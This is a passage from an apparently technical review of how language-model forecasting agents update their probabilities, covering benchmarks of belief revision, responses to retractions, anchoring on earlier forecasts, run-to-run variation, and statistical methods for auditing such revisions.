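*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) measures updates on real questions. Its benchmark, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item, based on 203 yes-or-no Metaculus questions with at least 100 forecasts each. To find news that might have mattered, the researchers treated each new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for articles from the week before it, and kept the one most similar to the comment. In a check of 20 pairs, 90 per cent of the articles were relevant.

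A model first answers as of the day the question appeared, without any news. It then answers again as of the article's date, this time given the article's title and headline. The researchers compare the change in the model's answer with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast. They label each change "up", "down" or "still", and small moves count as "still".

The test covered six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three had been trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, and three were counterparts without that training. The best, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, moved its forecast in the same direction as the crowd 35 per cent of the time. The other two reasoning models scored 34 and 25 per cent, and those without reasoning training scored 22 to 26. Guessing at random among three options would give 33. All six models' forecasts were further from the crowd's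 after the news than before it. The two larger reasoning models' scores fell to 32 and 30 per cent when they received every earlier article as well as the latest one. Adding the human forecast to the prompt brought no measurable improvement.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models update too cautiously. When they asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model matched the crowd 49 per cent of the time. They take this as evidence that the headlines were informative and that the models had trouble turning them into numbers. That may be right, but in this version of the test the larger models very often answered "still", meaning no change, which counts as correct whenever the crowd's forecast does not move.

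The method may also partly explain the low scores. The models never saw their first answer, so each "update" is the difference between two fresh forecasts, and random variation between runs can look like a revision. The formula for the crowd's confidence causes a more serious problem. It turns a community probability of 50 per cent into 0.50 but one of 100 per cent into only 0.73, so a rise from 55 to 70 per cent counts as about 0.08. It also uses the probability the crowd gave to the correct outcome, whereas the paper defines the model's figure as its probability of "yes". If the researchers computed the scores as printed, a model that moved with the crowd on a question that resolved "no" would count as moving the wrong way.

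Like a market price, the crowd's forecast is useful as a reference because it is less noisy than the outcome and is available before the event is decided. Yuan and colleagues instead argue that scoring against the outcome rewards a model for blind certainty, because a forecast of 100 per cent beats a justified 60 per cent whenever the event happens. That is true of one question, but over many questions the Brier score still favours the justified 60 per cent.

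Comparing a model with the crowd also has drawbacks. The crowd's forecast changes because of everything its members read and because time passes, while the model in EvolveCast sees one headline. The crowd can also be slow or wrong. When the best AI systems forecast about as well as superforecasters, some of their disagreements with the Metaculus community will be cases where the community should have updated and didn't. EvolveCast's models were far below that level, so the crowd is a reasonable standard for them, but how a current agent would do remains an open question.

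### Rules of logic, and what happens after a retraction

Logicians have their own account of rational revision, which deals with beliefs that a person either holds or doesn't. The best-known version is the AGM theory, named after its authors Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. *AGM-Bench* tests language models on six of its rules, or postulates. Applied to the budget, they come to roughly this:

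| Postulate | In plain words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Accept the new information | Told that the committee approved the budget, the agent believes it |
| Consistency | Don't end up with a contradiction | It stops believing that the committee rejected the budget |
| Inclusion | Add nothing that the old beliefs and the news don't imply | It doesn't conclude that the opposition is in favour too |
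| Vacuity | If the news contradicts nothing, give up nothing | It still believes that the vote is on 28 June |
| Extensionality | Treat two wordings of the same fact alike | "The committee approved it" and "it has the committee's approval" have the same effect |
| Preservation | Leave unrelated beliefs alone | News about the opposition doesn't change what it believes about the committee |

The benchmark tests seven models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. All seven usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions. But they systematically broke the rules of inclusion and preservation, so they changed more than the new information required. Over successive revisions, they kept retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new information didn't affect. The reasoning models did better than ordinary chat models on a single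 revision but deteriorated faster over several.

The original theory deals with one revision at a time. *Belief Revision*, a critique of that theory, explains that repeated revision is harder because a list of somebody's beliefs doesn't determine what they should believe after the next piece of news. That also depends on which beliefs they would give up first. A forecasting agent's notes have the same gap if they list facts without recording how firmly the agent holds each one and what supports it.

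*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) examines retractions closely. In its simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. The model picks candidate B, who has priority, and the researchers then withdraw that priority. In half the cases, B also has the highest score and should still win. In the other half, another candidate should win.

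Ten open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, all got the first question right. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1 per cent of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7 per cent when it should stay the same. They tended to drop the conclusion along with the reason. Writing a short explanation first raised the second figure to 74.5 per cent. In five of the models, an instruction to review the remaining evidence improved it by 8.6 points on this task and by an average of 3.2 points over four tasks.

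The agent in the budget example may have made this mistake when it lowered its forecast to 0.50 after the retraction instead of returning to 0.55. The opposite mistake, continuing to rely on the retracted claim, would have left the forecast closer to 0.70. Language models make both mistakes, so an auditor can't assume that a large drop after a retraction shows careful revision.

### Weak and strong evidence

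People make errors of both kinds too, and which one they make depends on the strength of the evidence. In the main experiment of *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 500 people saw one card from one of two decks and estimated which deck it had come from. Almost all moved in the right direction. But they treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was, and they underrated strong evidence. An earlier version of the paper fits a formula to the answers, with strength $S$ as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

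$$\hat S=0.88\times S^{0.76}$$

Applied to a budget forecast that stands at 0.55, it gives:

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio as people perceive it | Correct new forecast | Forecast from the perceived ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 1.83 | 1.82 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4.6 | 3.4 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler argue that this happens because people know a piece of news is good but not exactly how good, so they move their estimate of its strength towards a moderate value. Basketball fans given descriptions of a game overrated a basket in the first quarter and underrated one in the fourth. Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index showed a similar pattern. They moved too much when the settlement date was months away, and by the right amount or too little in the last two weeks. An auditor who uses a market price as the reference would include these errors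 in the benchmark.

The benchmarks above don't settle whether language models share this pattern. Imran and colleagues fitted one slope to weak and strong evidence together, and in the coin test the direction of the error depended on model size. An auditor should still test small and large pieces of news separately, so that opposite errors don't cancel out.

People also update differently depending on the task. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) found that participants given the same information underreacted when judging a hidden state and overreacted when forecasting an outcome that depended on it. The film-rating results are similar in that larger models were better at inferring the hidden type but overconfident about the rating. A good score for judging the situation is therefore weak evidence that a model forecasts well.

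### Auditing without an exact answer

Nobody can calculate the right posterior for a real question, but a test like ProteinWorld can still help an auditor diagnose a bad revision. If the agent handles known likelihoods correctly, its arithmetic probably didn't cause the error, and the auditor can concentrate on how it judges evidence. The test has to use the agent exactly as the operator runs it, because the same model can fail without reasoning and succeed with it, and an operator might switch reasoning off to save money.

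To examine the judgement itself, an auditor can borrow the idea behind the coherence coefficient. Suppose the largest opposition party promises to vote for the budget. In runs that can't see the forecast, the auditor asks the agent how probable such a promise would have been by this date if the budget were going to pass, and how probable if it were going to fail. Answers of 0.46 and 0.10 give a likelihood ratio of 4.6. If the agent raised its forecast only from 0.55 to 0.70, its update implies a ratio of 1.91. A single gap like this could be noise between conversations, so the auditor should repeat the questions, average the answers and look for a gap that recurs over many revisions. Agreement between the two ratios would show only that the agent is consistent, since it may misjudge the party in both its answers and its forecast.

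An auditor can get a firmer reference by adding information to a copy of the saved context and checking how the forecast changes. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) distinguishes information that should change a belief, information that should leave it unchanged and information that a model should ignore altogether, and the auditor can test each kind. To test a retraction, the auditor runs the agent on one copy that contains the newspaper's report and a notice withdrawing it for a reason unrelated to the budget, and on another copy that never contained the report. The two forecasts should agree. If repeated runs average 0.50 with the withdrawn report and 0.55 without it, the agent is overreacting to the retraction by five percentage points, whatever the true chance that the budget passes.

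## Anchoring to the agent's own earlier forecasts

An agent revising a forecast can usually see its previous answer, while an agent in a fresh run cannot. In the anchored budget revision from the first section, the largest opposition party promised its votes and the evidence pointed to 0.85, but the agent moved only from 0.55 to 0.70. To call this anchoring, an auditor has to show that seeing the 0.55 kept the new forecast too low. The agent may instead have underrated the promise, in which case its forecast would have been too low even if it hadn't seen the earlier one. The small models in the EvolveCast benchmark, for example, seemed to update too cautiously although they never saw their first answers.

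### How an earlier answer affects a new one

A model's answer can shift towards a number simply because that number appears in the text. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave four small Qwen and Llama models 100 questions with numerical answers and nine options each. Every prompt opened with a sentence about a slot machine. The sentence contained a number in one version and a string of X's in the control version. All four models' answers shifted towards the irrelevant number. The largest average shift, in an instruction-trained Qwen model, was a fifth of the distance between the lowest and highest options.

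The researchers then looked for the pathways inside the models that carry this effect. They ran the control prompt, kept the activity on selected connections, and overwrote everything else with activity from the run whose prompt contained the number. A limited part of the network accounted for most of the difference. Auditors can't do this with a closed model, whose internal activity they can't access. Owusu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models with low confidence were easy to anchor even when they had the right answer. This is a concern for forecasting, where low confidence is often justified.

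Agents also store reasons with their numbers, and they can later treat a tentative reason as fact. Goel and colleagues saw this in some FutureSim runs, where agents treated rationales and lessons from their own notes as settled and then made overconfident mistakes. In the budget forecast, a note might start as "one newspaper reports that the small party will vote in favour" and become "the small party supports the budget" when the agent next shortens its notes. The agent then has little reason to check whether the newspaper has retracted its report.

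Sometimes an agent sticks to its earlier forecasts because the operator told it to. The prompt for FutureSim's custom harness includes the rule "Do NOT re-predict questions from scratch unless you find specific new evidence." This is a sensible protection against drift, but an auditor who hasn't read the prompt could think the agent is biased when it is following instructions.

A model can also arrive at the same wrong answer twice because the error comes from the model itself. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model answered questions directly and then solved them with full written reasoning. When the direct answer was wrong, the reasoning often ended at the same wrong answer. A fresh forecast from the same model will probably repeat this kind of error rather than expose it.

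### Hiding a model's first answer from it

Researchers can find out how a language model would answer without seeing its earlier answer by deleting that answer from the context, which is hard to do with people because they remember what they said. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this method in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* to separate the effect of an earlier answer from the effect of new information.

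Their main test used Google's Gemma 3 12B and 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. The researchers calculated the model's confidence in its first answer from the probabilities it gave to the two answer letters. A second prompt repeated the question and either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice, supposedly from another model whose stated accuracy ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blank. There was no other model, so the researchers could choose the advice freely.

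Gemma changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5 per cent of the time when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39.2 and 85.0 per cent. With blank advice and a visible first answer, Gemma never changed its answer. Showing Gemma its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

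Gemma also erred in the opposite direction, by giving too much weight to opposing advice. If a model is 75 per cent confident and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule lowers the odds from 3 to 3 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.29, or a confidence of 0.56. When its answer was hidden, Gemma's moves after opposing advice averaged 2.58 times the correct size, which in this example would lower its confidence to 0.27. Agreeing advice moved it by almost the right amount. Advice that is right half the time on a two-way question carries no information, yet it usually reversed hidden answers that Gemma had held with a confidence below 0.77.

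The two errors show up in the gap between Gemma's final confidence in its first answer and the confidence that Bayes' rule would give:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

In the bottom row, the model came closer to the right confidence when it could see its earlier answer, because its attachment to that answer offset most of its overreaction to the advice. If an agent has both faults, hiding its earlier forecasts could make its revisions worse. A revision of about the right size also doesn't prove that the agent weighed its old answer and the news correctly.

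Further experiments tested simpler explanations for the bias. To check whether Gemma was merely copying its earlier answers, the researchers gave it the easy task of picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5 per cent of the planted answers but only 8.8 per cent of its own, so it was not merely copying. To check whether the bias arose because Gemma relied more on text in the prompt than on facts from training, they used invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt. The bias was about as large as before.

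The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2 per cent of the time when it was shown and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from models staying consistent with their own answers, not simply from anchoring on any answer they see. The comparison is weakened by the new prompt's warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which had not accompanied Gemma's own answer. The slot-machine experiment also shows that a number with no author can still influence a model.

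Other work supports the idea that authorship matters. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) covers a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Positive text about Vladimir Putin in the model's context could explain some of its later positivity towards him, but the effect was much larger when the researchers gave the model a sense of having chosen. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* adapts experiments on people to 19 models and finds that agents can favour their own initial choices when judging options.

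Kumaran and colleagues found the bias in three more models. Showing the model its earlier answer lowered the rate of changes by 16.7 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 points in GPT-4o and 24.5 points in o1-preview, an early reasoning model. When the advice disagreed with GPT-4o's answer, showing the answer made little difference, because the model changed it more than 80 per cent of the time in either case. They published a later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, but these models are much older than the agents people now use. The questions also had fixed answers and involved no news, so the size of the effect may be quite different in forecasting.

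### Starting from somebody else's bad forecasts

FutureSim, the day-by-day replay of news from January to March 2026, offers evidence from real forecasting questions. Its 330 questions have no fixed list of options. An agent names up to five possible answers and gives each a probability, and the score for a question is

$$1-\sum_o (p_o-y_o)^2$$

where $p_o$ is the probability of answer $o$, and $y_o$ is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. The sum includes the true answer even if the agent didn't name it. A certain and correct forecast scores 1, a certain and wrong one scores −1, and making no forecast scores 0. An agent that gives 0.6 to the wrong candidate for prime minister and 0.2 to the right one scores 1 − 0.36 − 0.64 = 0, no better than if it had said nothing.

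To compare how well agents recover from a bad start, Goel and colleagues started every agent from the first-day forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen3.6 Plus hardly improved. None of their scores had risen to zero by the end of March, although the software kept reporting these negative scores as questions resolved. The same models reached positive scores in the same harness when they started from their own forecasts.

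The result looks like anchoring, but it could also come from the custom harness's rule against re-predicting questions from scratch. An agent that followed this rule would keep a bad forecast until a specific piece of news arrived, even if it would never have made that forecast itself. The harness also stores forecasts in a column named "my_prediction", so the agents probably took Qwen's forecasts for their own. If Kumaran and colleagues are right about authorship, a different column name might have changed the result.

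Many of the bad forecasts may also have persisted because the agents never looked at them again. Only 46 of the 330 questions had at least one revision from every model. Scores on those questions rose very quickly, probably because strong news had prompted the revisions. An agent will end up close to its starting forecast if it never reopens a question or if it reopens the question but revises too little, and the operator would have to fix these two problems in different ways. The operator can tell them apart using an update log that records searches that led to no change.

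### Why GPT 5.5 did better when it started afresh

Goel and colleagues also compared GPT 5.5's revised forecasts with fresh ones. When it revised its forecasts throughout the replay, its top answer was right on 24.8 per cent of questions. When they asked it each question afresh one day before the answer was due, that rose to 31.2 per cent, or about 21 more questions. The model did use the news during the replay, since it got only 17.9 per cent right when the researchers froze the archive on the first day.

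Anchoring is one possible explanation for the gap. The rule against re-predicting is probably not the cause, because the prompt for the standard harness doesn't include it. But the fresh runs also had an advantage unrelated to earlier forecasts, since each handled only one question. In the replay, the agent had about 3,700 turns for 330 questions, or about 11 per question over three months, and it had to decide every day which questions to run searches for. It could easily have missed an article that a fresh run would have found.

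The higher accuracy also didn't clearly improve the probability score. Goel and colleagues attribute this to how the fresh runs divided their probabilities among the possible answers. Starting over would have helped a client who wants only the most likely answer, but would have done little for one who acts on the probabilities.

A better experiment would separately vary whether the agent sees its earlier forecasts and how many questions it handles at once. In one group of runs, the agent would handle one question at a time with its earlier forecast visible. In a second group, it would do the same with the forecast hidden. In a third, it would handle all the questions together without seeing its earlier forecasts. If the first group did as well as the second, divided attention would be the more likely cause of the gap.

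### What an old forecast is worth

An agent's notes from earlier forecasts can also help it. When Goel and colleagues prevented agents from writing and retrieving memories, all three models they tested did worse. The agents with memory had used it to store evidence they had already found, summaries of their reasoning, and feedback on resolved questions. Memory also kept them from drifting when a search returned only weak or stale articles.

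The experiment removed everything in the notes, so it doesn't measure how useful the old forecast is on its own. The question file also lists each agent's latest forecast, so the agents without memory probably still had their numbers and had lost only the reasons for them. That would explain why they were so easily swayed, because an agent that sees only 0.55 can't tell whether a new article adds anything to the evidence it has already counted.

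An old forecast can also stand in for evidence that the agent no longer has. Suppose the agent based its budget forecast of 0.55 on how past budgets fared and on the committee's approval, and the software has since cleared both from the context. The agent now reads only that the largest opposition party has promised its votes. That promise has a likelihood ratio of 4.6, so the agent should raise its forecast to 0.85. If the old forecast had been 0.40, the agent should have raised it to 0.75. The new forecast ought to depend on the old one here, because an agent that ignored the old forecast would lose the evidence behind it.

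If all the old evidence is still in the agent's context, the old forecast adds nothing to it. Using the forecast as a further reason to expect a "yes" would count the committee's approval twice.

### Testing whether the old number held a forecast back

The simplest test compares the revision with fresh forecasts. The auditor takes the saved context from the time of the revision, removes the earlier forecasts and every sentence that mentions them, and runs the agent several times. If the fresh forecasts average 0.85 while the agent moved from 0.55 to 0.70, the agent may have anchored on its old forecast. One such gap could come from chance or from something else in the deleted text, so the auditor should check whether revisions regularly fall between the old forecast and the fresh one. Once the events are decided, the auditor can also score both sets for accuracy. If the revisions score as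 well as the fresh forecasts, staying close to the old numbers did not make them less accurate.

The fresh run has to receive the same articles as the revising agent. In FutureSim the fresh runs did their own searches, so some of the difference may come from reading different articles. If the auditor asks the question a day later, the new forecast may include news that the agent couldn't have used. The layout of the evidence can also matter, since some small models in the coin test updated differently depending on whether the evidence came in one message or in many.

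An auditor can isolate the effect of the number by changing it. This has to be done at random, because old and new forecasts go together even in a perfect forecaster who bases both on much the same evidence. The auditor makes copies of one saved context that are identical except for the earlier forecast, and calculates an anchoring index. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses an index of this type for estimates of quantities, based on one that Jacowitz and Kahneman developed for people. For probabilities, the natural scale is the logarithm of the odds:

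$$\text{anchoring index}=\frac{\text{difference between the new log-odds}}{\text{difference between the log-odds shown}}$$

For the budget forecast, an auditor might give half of the runs an earlier forecast of 0.40 and the other half 0.70. All of the runs would also get the party's promise and the evidence behind the original forecast.

| Earlier forecast shown | Its log-odds | Average new forecast | Its log-odds |
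|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.405 | 0.62 | 0.490 |
| 0.70 | 0.847 | 0.77 | 1.208 |

The earlier forecasts shown to the agent differ by 1.252 in log-odds, and its new forecasts differ by 0.718, so the index is 0.718/1.252, or 0.57. More than half of the difference the auditor invented remains in the new forecasts. An agent that relied only on the evidence would have given about the same forecast in both cases, so its index would have been close to zero.

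If single forecasts vary with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, the index has a standard error of about 0.14 with ten runs for each number. That is small enough to distinguish an index of 0.57 from zero, but not an index of 0.15.

If the committee's approval and the past record are missing from the context, a perfect forecaster has an index of 1. With the party's promise as the only evidence, Bayes' rule turns 0.40 into 0.75 and 0.70 into 0.91, which preserves the whole difference in log-odds. An index of 0.57 would then mean that the agent relied too little on its old forecast. The same index can indicate anchoring or the opposite fault, depending on what the agent could still read, so a fair test has to hold the evidence constant and include everything the old forecast was based on.

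*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes updates in similar terms. For a yes-or-no question, its formula comes to

$$\text{new log-odds}=(1+a)\times\text{old log-odds}+\text{shift due to the evidence}$$

where $a$ depends on the model and the subject. Bayes' rule requires $a=0$ and a shift equal to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With a positive $a$ the model exaggerates the way it was already leaning, and with a negative one it discounts it. When only new evidence is in view, the index from the altered forecasts estimates $1+a$, provided that the model treats the number it sees as its own belief. The remaining shift shows how strongly it reacted to the news.

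Altered numbers can reveal the test to the agent. If its notes contain a page of reasons to expect the budget to pass but record an earlier forecast of 0.05, the agent may dismiss that forecast as a typing error. The auditor should use believable numbers and remove any mention of the original forecast from the notes.

The last variation changes the stated author. The auditor keeps the number the same but attributes it to the agent's own earlier run in some copies, to another forecasting system in others, and to a random number generator in the rest. If all the evidence is in view, the index should be close to zero with any of these labels. If it is high only when the forecast appears to be the agent's own, the agent has the bias that Kumaran and colleagues found, and the operator could try presenting old forecasts without naming their author. If the number has the same effect when attributed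 to a random number generator, changing the label won't help.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Findings from 2026 conflict. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested models on reasoning problems with made-up words, where a general rule holds until an exception turns up. A model might learn that an object has some property by default, answer a question about it, and then read a fact that overrides the rule. The anchoring rate is the share of cases in which the correct answer changed and the model kept its first answer.

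On these problems, the rate was 0.43 for GPT-5.1 and 0.48 for Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode. With the mode on, Qwen's rate fell to 0.03. GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before it answers, had a rate of 0.02. The rates also depend on the type of problem. When objects inherited properties from a larger class, the rate was only 0.05 for GPT-5.1 but 0.64 for the small Gemma-4-E4B.

Some models recognised that a fact weakened their conclusion and still kept it. GPT-5-mini labelled such facts correctly 95.4 per cent of the time but gave the right new answer only 20.3 per cent of the time. Its low anchoring rate shows, however, that it seldom kept its first answer to the end. An agent might likewise log that the opposition's refusal makes a budget less likely and then leave the probability unchanged. Sadhu and colleagues didn't test the models with their earlier answers hidden, so poor logic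 may account for some of what they call anchoring.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found no benefit from reasoning. The study tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek R1, on 30 management scenarios, five of them about anchoring, in versions with and without an irrelevant number (the anchor). Every model's answers moved towards the anchor, by an average of 16 per cent of the answer scale. The shift was as large at the highest amount of reasoning as with none.

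Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but the models often used far fewer. GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and Claude averaged 620 at the highest setting. The results don't extend beyond about 3,400 tokens, and an agent working on a hard forecast may write far more.

The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. In *DERELAB* the correct answer follows from the rules, so a model that works through them can see that its first answer no longer holds. A management scenario has no such calculation to correct the estimate. Forecasts that agents keep for months involve both kinds of task. Reasoning should help an agent notice that a deadline has passed or that a bill needs two more votes, but it may help much less when the agent has to judge how much weight to give a politician's promise.

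### Prompts and designs that reduce anchoring

Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth on average (p = 0.057). Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that prompting models to make rational decisions reduces their biases in general. But in an earlier study that Jhang reviews, stronger GPT models kept anchoring even when the prompt told them to ignore the anchor or reason step by step.

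Jhang tested another popular remedy, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one. The questions were about facts, and the prompts included a number from a random generator, either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. Asking for five estimates lowered the anchoring index from about 0.95 to 0.34 for the small Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A remedy that reduces anchoring in one model can therefore increase it in another, so an operator should repeat the altered-forecast test after any change of model or prompt.

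The same study found small anchoring indices for two recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. This is encouraging, but a model that can already answer a question correctly doesn't need an anchor. GPT-6.1 Sol did so well on the trial questions that Jhang dropped its formal anchoring tests. An open forecasting question leaves an agent much more room to be influenced, and the earlier forecast in its notes looks far more relevant than a randomly generated number.

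A developer can also change the agent so that it doesn't see its old probability while it judges the news. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a variant of its agent that does this:

1. The software removes the probability from the belief state and leaves the summary of the evidence.
2. In one call, the model rates from 0 to 10 how typical the new search result would be if the event were going to happen. In a separate call, it rates the same result on the assumption that the event won't happen.
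3. The software converts the two ratings into a likelihood ratio and uses it to update the old odds.

The final step still uses the old forecast, as Bayes' rule requires, but that forecast can't influence the model's assessment of the evidence. When the developer asked for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio directly, in a single call, the answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign.

*LEAP* (2026) leaves out the old forecast. It starts from a base rate, such as how often past budgets passed on time, and multiplies in a likelihood for each piece of evidence after grouping items that share a source. Someone using this method to keep a forecast up to date could recalculate the probability from the full list of evidence each time, with no earlier answer to anchor on. The result would depend heavily on how complete the list is and how well the model rates each item. If the model overrated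 each of ten independent reports by a factor of 1.1, the final odds would be 2.6 times too high.

Both designs give an auditor a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, which ordinary agents don't record. For the budget revision from 0.55 to 0.70, the auditor could then see from the log whether the agent had given the party's promise a likelihood ratio of 4.6 or only 1.9.

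## Changes with no new evidence behind them

A forecast can also move when no news has arrived. Suppose the budget forecast stands at 0.55 on Monday and 0.70 on Thursday, and the log lists no new article in between. The agent may have landed on a different number by chance, or its other reading may have affected the answer. Answering the same question repeatedly can shift a model's probabilities too, and so can a new model that the operator installed on Wednesday. An auditor can separate these causes by re-running the agent from its saved context and changing one thing at a time:

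| Possible cause | What the auditor keeps the same | What the auditor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | Everything | Nothing; the agent simply runs again |
| Accumulated context | The evidence about this question | The unrelated text and notes around it |
| Repeated asking | The evidence and the date | How often the agent has already answered |
| New model, prompt or search tool | The saved evidence | The part that the operator replaced |
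| Passing time | The evidence | The date |

Passing time differs from the other causes because a quiet month often should change a forecast.

### Run-to-run variation

On the WorldAtlas question, all five runs of the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster started at 0.50, and their final forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.20. The forecasts diverged because the runs made different searches and found different pages. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* presents this question as an illustration, so it may be an extreme case.

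In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at the company FutureSearch ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 hard questions. The standard deviation of the eight forecasts averaged 0.08, and on 38 per cent of the questions some forecasts were above 0.50 and others below. All the runs searched the same frozen collection of web pages, so news can't explain the differences. But the researchers chose these questions partly because another model's forecasts varied a lot on them, so the spread on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

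*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) lists three sources of this variation: a model's random choice of words, differences in search results, and small irregularities in the computation that operators generally can't switch off. Searching may matter most. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model gave three forecasts for each of 6,075 inputs, with no searching in between. Only about 4 per cent of the variance was between repeated answers to the same input, and the rest was between inputs. Agents that use tools can vary in more ways. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that they tend to repeat the same sequence of tools from run to run but vary details such as the search queries.

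Keeping a belief state can reduce the spread between runs. On market questions, it cut the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster's average standard deviation from 0.094 to 0.030 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.105 to 0.032 with Gemini 3 Flash, but with GPT-5.4 the spread rose slightly. The prompts also included the market price, which probably helped keep the forecasts from different runs close to each other.

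### How large a revision has to be

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of single runs on the same evidence, and suppose the operator averages $n$ runs for each version. If the runs are independent, 95 per cent of the differences between two versions that are due to chance alone will be smaller than

$$\text{threshold}=1.96\times s\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The 2 is there because both versions contain noise. With $s=0.08$ and one run per version, the threshold is 1.96 × 0.08 × 1.414 = 0.22. A move from 0.55 to 0.70 is well below that, so the auditor shouldn't read it as a change of view. With five runs per version, the threshold drops to 0.10, and the same move is too large to attribute to chance.

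| Spread of single runs | Threshold with 1 run | With 5 runs | With 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

A revision below the threshold may still be right, but the auditor can't distinguish it from noise without more runs. One in twenty differences caused by chance will exceed the threshold, so an agent that revises 330 forecasts weekly would set off about 16 false alarms each week. Replacing 1.96 with 3.29 cuts this to about one every three weeks, but raises the five-run threshold for a spread of 0.08 from 0.10 to 0.17.

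Percentage points are a poor unit for measuring changes near 0 and 1. A spread of 8 percentage points around a forecast of 0.50 is about 0.32 in log-odds. If the noise is the same size in log-odds everywhere, it amounts to only 1.5 percentage points around 0.95. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 could then be a real change of view even though a fall from 0.55 to 0.50 is not. It's safer to calculate the threshold in log-odds. It's also safer to estimate the spread from many questions together, because five runs on one question give only a rough figure.

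The formula also assumes that the new version is independent of the old one, which is not true of an agent that reads its own notes. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded every two days what four web search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions, starting on 14 September 2026, and later replayed the records to language models. Without memory, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its forecast by an average of 8.4 percentage points from one date to the next, and it moved in the same direction as the market only half the time. With its previous forecast and notes, it changed by an average of 4.5 points and moved in the market's direction 59 per cent of the time. Much of the extra movement without memory was therefore probably noise. The notes improved accuracy only slightly, from a Brier score of 0.237 to 0.228 averaged over each question's dates.

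If an agent keeps notes, the auditor can measure the threshold directly. The auditor restores the context from just before the revision, tells the agent that no news has arrived, and runs it perhaps fifty times. The results show how far the agent's forecast moves without new evidence. If the real revision lies well outside that range and the other controls find nothing, the agent may have reconsidered older evidence, as it did on the WorldAtlas question when its forecast went from 0.65 to 0.28.

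Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the runs share. On 45 per cent of FutureSearch's hard questions, all eight runs were on the wrong side of 0.50. Some of those forecasts may have been good even though the less likely outcome occurred, but a steady average doesn't show that a forecast is correct. Aitchison and colleagues recommend mixing models because runs of one model add little new information. Their best team of five forecasts drew on four different models. An operator who follows this advice has more models to replace over the life of a forecast, and each replacement can change the forecast.

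### Text that contains no news

An auditor can also give the agent information that shouldn't change its forecast. Zeng and Zhang (2026) did this with hospital records in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*. The small model Qwen3-8B estimated the risk that intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours, before and after reading additional information. In 4,545 cases, neutral information produced no change. Redundant information changed the estimate by an average of 0.74 percentage points and left it unchanged in 97 per cent of cases. Evidence that a patient's breathing had become much worse raised it by 45 points.

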